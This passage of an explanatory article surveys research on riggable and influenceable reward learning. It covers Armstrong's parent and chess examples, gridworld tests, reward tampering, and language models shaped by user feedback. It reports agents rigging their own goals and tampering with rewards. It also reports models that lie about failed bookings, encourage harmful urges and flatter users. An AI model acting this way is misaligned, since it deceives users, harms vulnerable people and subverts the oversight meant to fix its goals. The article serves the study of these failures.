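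The same gap appears in a version of the two guards puzzle. *Learning and manipulating learning* classes an AI as learning properly if it immediately asks a guard at random whether humans prefer cake or death and takes the answer as final. On hearing "cake", the AI learns that either this guard is truthful and humans prefer cake, or the guard is lying and they prefer death, which is a real fact but not the one its designers wanted. But because the guards always disagree, an AI that picks the guard itself also decides its own goal, just as in worlds BD and DB. The process is uninfluenceable only if something outside the AI's control picks the guard.

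### Losing at chess on purpose

Armstrong and colleagues use chess to show that an agent can exploit an unriggable learning process. A coin toss decides the agent's side and reward function. On heads, it plays white with the reward function $R_{\text{white}}$, which is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails, it plays black with $R_{\text{black}}=1-R_{\text{white}}$. Before the toss, the agent can do nothing or take an action called "inv", which swaps the reward functions but not the sides.

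The process is unriggable because the agent ends up with $R_{\text{white}}$ with probability 1/2 whether it does nothing (and gets $R_{\text{white}}$ on heads) or swaps (and gets it on tails). The agent still prefers to swap, because it then plays white when it wants white not to win and black when it wants white to win, so it can collect the full reward by resigning. Without the swap, it would have to play well.

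The coin lands heads in one world and tails in the other, whatever the agent does. When the coin lands heads, the learned reward function is $R_{\text{white}}$ if the agent did nothing and $R_{\text{black}}$ if it made a swap. Both histories occur only in the heads world, so the reward function depends on the agent's action and the process is influenceable.

Now change the worlds so that "inv" turns the coin over before the agent sees it:

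| Hidden face | Agent does nothing | Agent takes "inv" | Reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | sees heads, plays white | sees tails, plays black | $R_{\text{white}}$ |
| tails | sees tails, plays black | sees heads, plays white | $R_{\text{black}}$ |

The learning rule and the probability of every history are the same as before. But here the hidden face determines the reward function, so the process is uninfluenceable. The action changes only which side the agent plays. The agent still takes "inv" and resigns, but in this world doing so is an easy way to achieve a goal that was settled before it acted.

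The two versions differ only in a joint probability. Suppose one agent does nothing and another takes "inv" with the same coin. The probability that both see heads is 1/2 in the original version and 0 in the reversed one. The versions are therefore equivalent but not counterfactually equivalent, and only this difference determines whether an agent is manipulating the goal or learning it.

### Matching an unriggable process with an uninfluenceable one

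Armstrong and colleagues proved that for every unriggable process $\rho$ with prior $\xi$, there is a process $\rho'$ that is uninfluenceable for a prior $\xi'$ over a possibly larger set of environments. Both priors give each next observation the same probability after every history and action, and both processes have the same expected reward function after every complete history. A policy's value depends only on these probabilities and expected reward functions, so the same policies are optimal for both processes. As in the chess example, changing the process and prior in this way preserves equivalence but may not preserve counterfactual equivalence.

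For the parents under the uniform prior, the proof keeps the four worlds and changes the rewards. It starts from the average $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ and adds a correction for each parent: $\tfrac12(R_B-R_D)$ if that parent would say "banker", and the reverse if "doctor". This gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\eta'(BB)&=\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D,\\
\eta'(BD)=\eta'(DB)&=\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D,\\
\eta'(DD)&=\tfrac32R_D-\tfrac12R_B.
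\end{aligned}$$

With $R_B=10$ and $R_D=1$, these functions give rewards of 14.5, 5.5 and −3.5. After $MB$, the child considers BB and BD equally likely, so the average is $(14.5+5.5)/2=10$, as before. After $MD$, it is $(5.5-3.5)/2=1$. The correction for the parent the child did not ask averages to zero, and the proof needs unriggability for this step.

However, the child no longer learns either of its original goals. In world BB, its reward function penalizes success as a doctor. The new functions are also not unique, since $2R_B$ for BB, $2R_D$ for DD and zero for the other worlds work equally well.

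For longer lives, the proof draws an independent observation for every possible sequence of actions. This discards any link between what the agent sees and what it would have seen if it had acted differently. Applying this construction to the agreement prior would replace two worlds with four and introduce the odd rewards, even though the process was already uninfluenceable.

An uninfluenceable counterpart may also need worlds that the modeller knows to be impossible. In a variant from Armstrong and colleagues, both parents write down their answers, and the child picks a parent, then sees both answers but follows only the chosen parent's. If the mother wrote "banker" and the father "doctor", the child knows which of the four worlds it is in and that picking the other parent would have changed its career. To find an uninfluenceable counterpart, the proof adds twelve worlds in which the child's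 choice alters what the parents have already written. All sixteen worlds are equally likely, and the impossible ones balance out so that the observed frequencies stay the same.

Armstrong's 2021 account of the theorem instead keeps the reward functions but changes the possible worlds. A ghost has an opinion on the child's career. Once the child chooses a parent, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. There are now two worlds, one for each opinion, and the ghost favours banking with probability $P(BB)+P(BD)$. Because $P(BD)=P(DB)$, the child hears "banker" from either parent as often as before. The process is uninfluenceable, and the child learns the ordinary reward functions $R_B$ and $R_D$. The same would be true if, instead of a ghost, the parents agreed on an answer beforehand.

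This approach works for any two distinct reward functions, over any finite number of turns. Let $P(R\mid h)$ be the probability that the process will settle on $R$, given a partial history $h$; unriggability makes this independent of the policy. Draw $R$ at the start, and let the world $\mu_R$ produce observations with probability

$$P(o\mid ha,\mu_R)=P(o\mid ha,\xi)\,\frac{P(R\mid hao)}{P(R\mid h)}.$$

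These probabilities add up to one because the agent's expected belief in $R$ does not change. Observations that favour $R$ become more common in $\mu_R$, and averaging over the possible $R$ restores the original frequencies. The formula gives the ghost in the parents example and the reversed coin in the chess example.

With three or more reward functions, an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose the mother's answer selects $R_B$ or $R_D$ with equal probability, while asking the father always selects the blend $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$. The process is unriggable because the expected reward function is the same whichever parent the agent asks. But no reward function chosen at the start could match both the mother's answer and the father's, so the theorem's construction must change what the agent learns and preserves only the average.

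### What a diary does to the balance

Armstrong also argued in 2021 that processes which are unriggable but influenceable are fragile. They depend on a coincidence, such as BD and DB having exactly equal probability, and new information will usually remove it. Suppose the child, starting from the uniform prior, finds the mother's diary and learns that she would say "banker". Asking her now gives an expected reward of 10, while asking the father still gives 5.5. If she would instead say "doctor", the child does better to ask the father. Reading the diary first raises the child's average reward from 5.5 to 7.75 and its chance of becoming a banker from 1/2 to 3/4.

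The definition of unriggability covers every partial history, so a process that allows such a diary is riggable from the start. The ghost's diary would be harmless. Both parents' answers have the same cause, so the diary would change what the child expects to hear from each of them by the same amount.

Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's comparison of formalisms, suggested an analogy with treatment effects in statistics. An individual treatment effect is the difference a treatment makes to one person, and the average treatment effect is the mean of these differences. Carey likened uninfluenceability to a zero individual effect and unriggability to a zero average effect. If each world is a patient and the treatment is asking the mother instead of the father, the effect on the chance of becoming a banker is +1 in BD, −1 in DB and 0 in the other two worlds. Under the uniform prior, these effects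 average to zero even though two of them are nonzero. Researchers can estimate the average effect from a clinical trial, but they cannot observe both outcomes for the same patient. Similarly, the probabilities of histories show whether a process is riggable, but not whether it is influenceable.

### Are human values there to be learned?

Uninfluenceable learning needs a fact that is settled independently of the agent, and human values may not be one. One commenter on Armstrong's 2017 definition described an optimistic and a pessimistic view. An optimist would say that the starting state should obviously determine the result. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, already assumes this, as does its cooperative version, in which a person and a robot pursue a reward that only the person knows. A pessimist would reply that people construct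 their deepest values by reflecting over time, so any model that treats those values as an existing cause of behaviour will learn the wrong ones.

Another commenter objected that a person's values already exist implicitly in the algorithm their brain runs. The algorithm may have several interpretations, the commenter argued, but some are more natural than others, and a preference for simplicity should select the right one. The commenter also asked why anyone should care now how a long reflection turns out if values appear only at the end of it.

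The original commenter answered by distinguishing narrow values, such as having a pleasant time or staying in control of one's AI systems, from ambitious values about how the universe should be in the long run. The brain's algorithm produces both behaviour and, after reflection, ambitious values, but those values do not cause the earlier behaviour. Caring about the reflection is a narrow value that people already have. On this view, a process could still learn narrow values as existing facts. Ambitious values are harder to learn this way, because an agent that talks to people while they reflect may change what they conclude. One could instead ask what they would have concluded without the agent, which is the kind of fact the default-policy construction uses.

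Armstrong thought that almost every learning process involving human interaction has problems of this sort, and that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning avoids them in principle but not in practice. In a later exchange, a critic pointed out that an agent playing such a cooperative game optimally has no reason to rig its learning relative to the game's own prior. Armstrong agreed, provided that the prior and the updates concern things the AI can't influence. But a learning process can have a prior and an update rule and still be riggable. His example was an AI that starts with even odds on cake and death and updates on what the programmer says, so it gains by influencing the programmer.

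Another participant in these discussions could not construct any Bayesian agent that manipulates its learning in this way. The participant saw only two ways the problem could arise. Designers could dictate how the agent updates without modelling what the observations are evidence of, or they could use a model in which the agent's actions cause the user's preferences. Both seemed unlikely choices to the participant. Armstrong's programmer example is a case of the first, since it specifies what the AI should conclude from each answer but not why the programmer would give it.

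## Making a learning process uninfluenceable with a default policy

Armstrong and colleagues make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent learn from what people would have told it had it behaved in some fixed way, which its actual behaviour cannot change. They illustrate this with an agent told to maximise a reward function written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what someone wrote there an hour ago, the agent has nothing to manipulate. If it refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from that message about what would otherwise have been there.

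The general construction needs a default policy $\pi$, a fixed way of behaving that the agent considers but need not follow. For each environment $\mu$, one works out which complete histories $\pi$ would produce and what the original process $\rho$ would learn from them:

$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n,\rho).$$

Each environment now has its own probabilities for the reward functions, as the definition of "uninfluenceable" requires. The agent's actual history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in.

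If the default policy in the parent example is to ask the mother, the child tries to find out what she would say. The father's answer gives no information about hers under the uniform prior, but fully reveals it under the agreement prior. Under the split prior, the child knows before asking anyone that it should become a banker.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic method that only makes a process unriggable. It corrects what the agent learns after each action so that the average matches what the default policy would give. Suppose the default action always yields $R$, while another action yields $R$ or $R'$ with equal probability. After the second action, the corrected process yields either $\tfrac32R-\tfrac12R'$ or $\tfrac12R+\tfrac12R'$, which average to $R$. The default-policy construction yields $R$ in every case.

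### Where the chance is

Armstrong first proposed the construction in 2017 for POMDPs, with starting states in place of environments. He noticed that it was flawed because it can give different results for two counterfactually equivalent POMDPs.

In his example, the agent can wait for a human's answer or pick a reward function at random. Suppose the default policy is to wait. One POMDP has a single starting state, and the human's choice is a chance event that happens after the agent decides to wait. From that state, the default policy leads to each reward function with probability 1/2. The agent always knows its starting state, so its probabilities stay at 1/2 even after the human answers. In the other POMDP, the starting state determines the human's choice, so the answer reveals the starting state and the agent learns what the human wants.

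An obvious remedy is to use a deterministic form of the environment, in which all randomness is in the initial state. An environment has many such forms, but they all give the same result. This is an inference from Armstrong's 2018 proof that all deterministic forms yield the same pure learning processes, though he did not draw this conclusion at the time.

That proof groups starting states that no agent could tell apart. If the default policy is deterministic, all states in a group produce the same history under it, so $\rho$ gives them the same probabilities for the reward functions. The matching group in any other deterministic form is equally likely and gets the same probabilities, so the agent reaches the same conclusions in both forms. A stochastic default policy is a weighted mixture of deterministic ones, so the argument covers it too.

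The forms agree only if they are counterfactually equivalent. A child whose default policy is to ask the mother learns everything from the father's answer if the parents share a coin, and nothing if they have separate coins. The designer cannot tell from observed frequencies whether the parents share a coin, so the designer has to assume one or the other, and the child's goal depends on that assumption.

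### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a simulated robot in a grid four squares wide and three high. The robot starts in the middle row, with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money is directly to the north and a stethoscope directly to the south. Reaching the money earns 10 under $R_B$, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under $R_D$, and every turn subtracts 0.1 under both. The first parent the robot visits determines its reward function. If it visits neither, each function keeps probability 1/2. An episode ends when the robot reaches the money or the stethoscope, walks into a wall, or has taken ten steps.

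The standard robot uses this learning process directly. The counterfactual robot has a default policy of moving east three times, which would take it to the mother and then into the wall, so it tries to maximise whichever reward function the mother would name. Both robots learned by Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Armstrong and colleagues ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each set-up.

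The table shows the value of each robot's best policy. For the standard robot, the nominal value uses the reward function it ends up with, and the true value uses the one the mother would name.

| Prior | Counterfactual robot | Standard robot, nominal | Standard robot, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| BD certain | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| DD certain | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Four equally likely worlds | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
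| Parents agree | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When BD is certain, the counterfactual robot goes straight to the money. The standard robot also knows that the mother would say "banker", but its reward function becomes $R_B$ only if it visits her, so it walks to her and back first, which takes five turns instead of one.

When DD is certain, visiting either parent would commit the standard robot to $R_D$, under which it could earn at most 0.7. It therefore avoids both parents, stays undecided between the two reward functions and takes the money, which is worth $\tfrac12\times10-0.1=4.9$ by its own measure. Judged by the mother's answer, $R_D$, taking the money only wastes a turn.

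With four equally likely worlds, the standard robot asks the father because he is closer. It earns 9.7 in BB and 0.7 in DD, but in the other two worlds it follows the wrong parent and gets −0.3, for an average of 2.45. If the parents always agree, both robots ask the father.

The mother's answer is correct only by stipulation, which favours the robot whose default policy is to ask her. If the father's answer counted as correct instead, the standard robot's 5.2 in the third case would be its true value, and the counterfactual robot's would be 2.25. The experiments show that the construction makes a robot pursue the goal its default policy would have produced, but they don't show that this goal is the right one.

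The construction also doesn't guarantee that the robot will ask. In the third case, taking the money without asking is worth 4.9 to the counterfactual robot, only 0.1 less than visiting the mother. If she stood one square farther away, the robot would skip the visit.

### Losing reward under every candidate

In the first case, the standard robot's detour lowers its score under both reward functions. Going straight to the money scores 9.9 instead of 9.5 under $R_B$, and −0.1 instead of −0.5 under $R_D$. Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy "sacrifices reward with certainty" if another policy is sure to score higher under every reward function the agent might learn.

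An earlier forum post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, describes the same behaviour, and a comment on the post gives a more alarming example. An agent can give a person heroin or ask first. If it gives the heroin, it sees the person's ecstasy and learns a reward function that assigns 5 to giving and 7 to asking. If it asks, the person refuses, and it learns one that assigns −1 to giving and 1 to asking. Asking is two points better under both functions, but the agent gives the heroin because it then gets 5, compared with 1 if it asks.

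Armstrong and colleagues' theorem states that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another, in a way that preserves weighted averages, and leaves the rest of the learning process alone. For the parents under the split prior, this relabelling works:

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
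|---|---|---|
| New $R_B$ | 1 | 2 |
| New $R_D$ | −1 | 0 |

Asking the father is one point better under both functions. But asking the mother leaves the child with the new $R_B$ and a score of 1, while asking the father leaves it with the new $R_D$ and a score of 0, so the child asks the mother. The general proof uses the same kind of scoring at a point where two actions lead to different average reward functions.

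The theorem also implies that the best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. This is true with two candidate reward functions, as in the gridworld, but it can fail with four. In the following counterexample, an agent chooses X or Y and then sees a fair coin land heads or tails. The bold number in each column marks the function it learns:

| | X, heads | X, tails | Y, heads | Y, tails |
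|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | **2** | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| $R_2$ | −2 | **2** | 3 | 3 |
| $R_3$ | 0 | 0 | **1** | 5 |
| $R_4$ | 0 | 0 | 5 | **1** |

The process is unriggable because the average learned function is the same for X and Y ($R_1+R_2=R_3+R_4$ in every column). Y scores higher than X under each of the four functions, but the agent chooses X because X is worth 2 to it and Y only 1.

The published proof picks a threshold for each function, between the highest score under one policy and the lowest under the other, and assumes that thresholds average the same way the functions do. They cannot here, because the thresholds for $R_1$ and $R_2$ lie between 2 and 3, and those for $R_3$ and $R_4$ lie between 0 and 1.

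Uninfluenceable processes avoid the problem regardless of the number of candidate reward functions. If the environment alone determines the reward function, a policy that scores higher under every candidate also scores higher on average.

### Manipulation in pursuit of a fixed goal

An agent that cannot influence its goal may still manipulate people to achieve it. One critic of the 2020 paper imagined a learning process that always selects a reward function measuring how much the agent's human teacher smiles. The process is uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with drugs that cause smiling. The critic thought this mathematical approach was probably a dead end without further constraints, and suggested modelling the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the environment.

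The example is correct, and a default policy would not help, since the reward function is the same under every policy. Uninfluenceability restricts how an agent gets its goal, but not what it does to achieve it. This restriction is still useful, because even a well-chosen reward function gives no protection if the agent can replace it with an easier one.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap when people's preferences change over time. They compare eight objectives, one of which scores each step by the preferences the person would have had if the AI had done nothing. This is close to the default-policy construction, with inaction as the default.

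In one example from the paper, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. Left alone, he never pursues it. An assistant that serves the preferences he would have had without it pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even after he comes to dislike it, because its actions cannot change the preferences it serves.

Carroll and colleagues found that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious. Their most cautious objective allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have, and in some of their examples only inaction meets this condition.

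### Choosing a default policy and predicting its results

In 2017, Armstrong suggested doing nothing or acting only to learn as default policies. Doing nothing is less intrusive, but people may never state their wishes to an inactive agent. If the gridworld robot's default policy were to visit neither parent, each reward function would have probability 1/2 in every world, and the robot would take the money whatever the parents thought. A policy of acting only to learn would get more answers, but it might get them by pressuring people. The agent would not have to actually apply this pressure, but it would still adopt the goal that people would have stated under it.

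The agent must also predict what its default policy would have led to. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies this in a gridworld with rocks and diamonds. The agent's initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects it to reward diamonds and penalise rocks, but the agent can also step on squares that change the rewards directly. A standard agent changes the rewards so that both objects are valuable, then collects both. A counterfactual agent, whose default policy is to go to the user and stay there, predicts that the user would have corrected the function, so it collects diamonds.

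To make this prediction, the agent must have learned how the user makes corrections, and the user must respond the same way in the real and imagined cases. Everitt and colleagues compare this with direct learning, in which the agent treats the user's feedback as evidence about a hidden intended reward function. The agent never observes that function, so designers must specify how feedback depends on it. If they assume a roughly rational user, the agent may misread feedback that it has itself corrupted. The counterfactual approach replaces this assumption with one about cause and effect.

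A default policy may cause the agent to ignore real corrections. If the agent does something unexpected and the user objects, the objection may not count, because the user would have had no reason to object under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a learning process humans can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in its learning process, so that the user can replace the process if it causes problems.

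*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses no counterfactual predictions. Its agent draws two actions independently, carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. If the action it carries out inflates the ratings, the benefit goes to whichever action it asked about, so tampering brings no systematic advantage as long as it raises every rating by the same amount. That condition would fail if an agent persuaded its supervisor to favour one particular action. In a simulated 3D world, these agents avoided tampering and still did their tasks well, while standard agents tampered.

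### Language models that influence their feedback

Companies already train language models on feedback from ordinary users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training with "Love" reactions from users of Meta's chatbot, alongside separate measures of helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to a company statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

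In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the problem by repeatedly training a small language model on simulated users' ratings of its answers. In one task, the model tried to book travel with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

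In another task, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges. Even when only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Adding safety data to training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

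Whether Armstrong and colleagues' theory covers these results depends on what counts as the reward function. If the reward function is the number of good ratings, it is fixed, and the manipulation resembles drugging the teacher to produce smiles. If a good rating is supposed to be evidence of what the user wants, a process that treats every rating as accurate is riggable, because lying about a booking makes a favourable conclusion more likely. A default policy of honesty would remove this incentive, but the developer would have to predict how each user would have rated an honest assistant. *RLHS* (2025) instead has people give feedback after seeing a simulation of what would follow from the model's answer, so a false claim about a booking has less effect on the rating.

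Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied a case closer to an agent that shapes its own reward function. In a common training method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model trains to score highly on those predictions. Hahm and colleagues deliberately prepared a model to give good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor answers that did not. Another language model, standing in for human judges, compared the answers. It had no preference for the word, but in 41% of the resulting pairs the preferred answer contained it and the rejected one did not, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. Human judges showed a similar pattern. Further training raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%.

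The theory covers part of this result. The learned reward depends on how the model behaved while the researchers collected comparisons, so the process is influenceable. But the researchers built in this behaviour, so the model did not choose it to make its goal easier. Training also took place in separate stages, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' agent learns and acts throughout one life.

An analogue of a default policy would be to learn the reward from another model's answers. Hahm and colleagues tried something similar. They took reward models from elsewhere that had no bias towards the word "AI" and used them to select the highest-scoring of several answers. The more answers they sampled, the more often the selected one mentioned "AI", because the answers that did were better. The effect disappeared when answers with and without the word were of similar quality.
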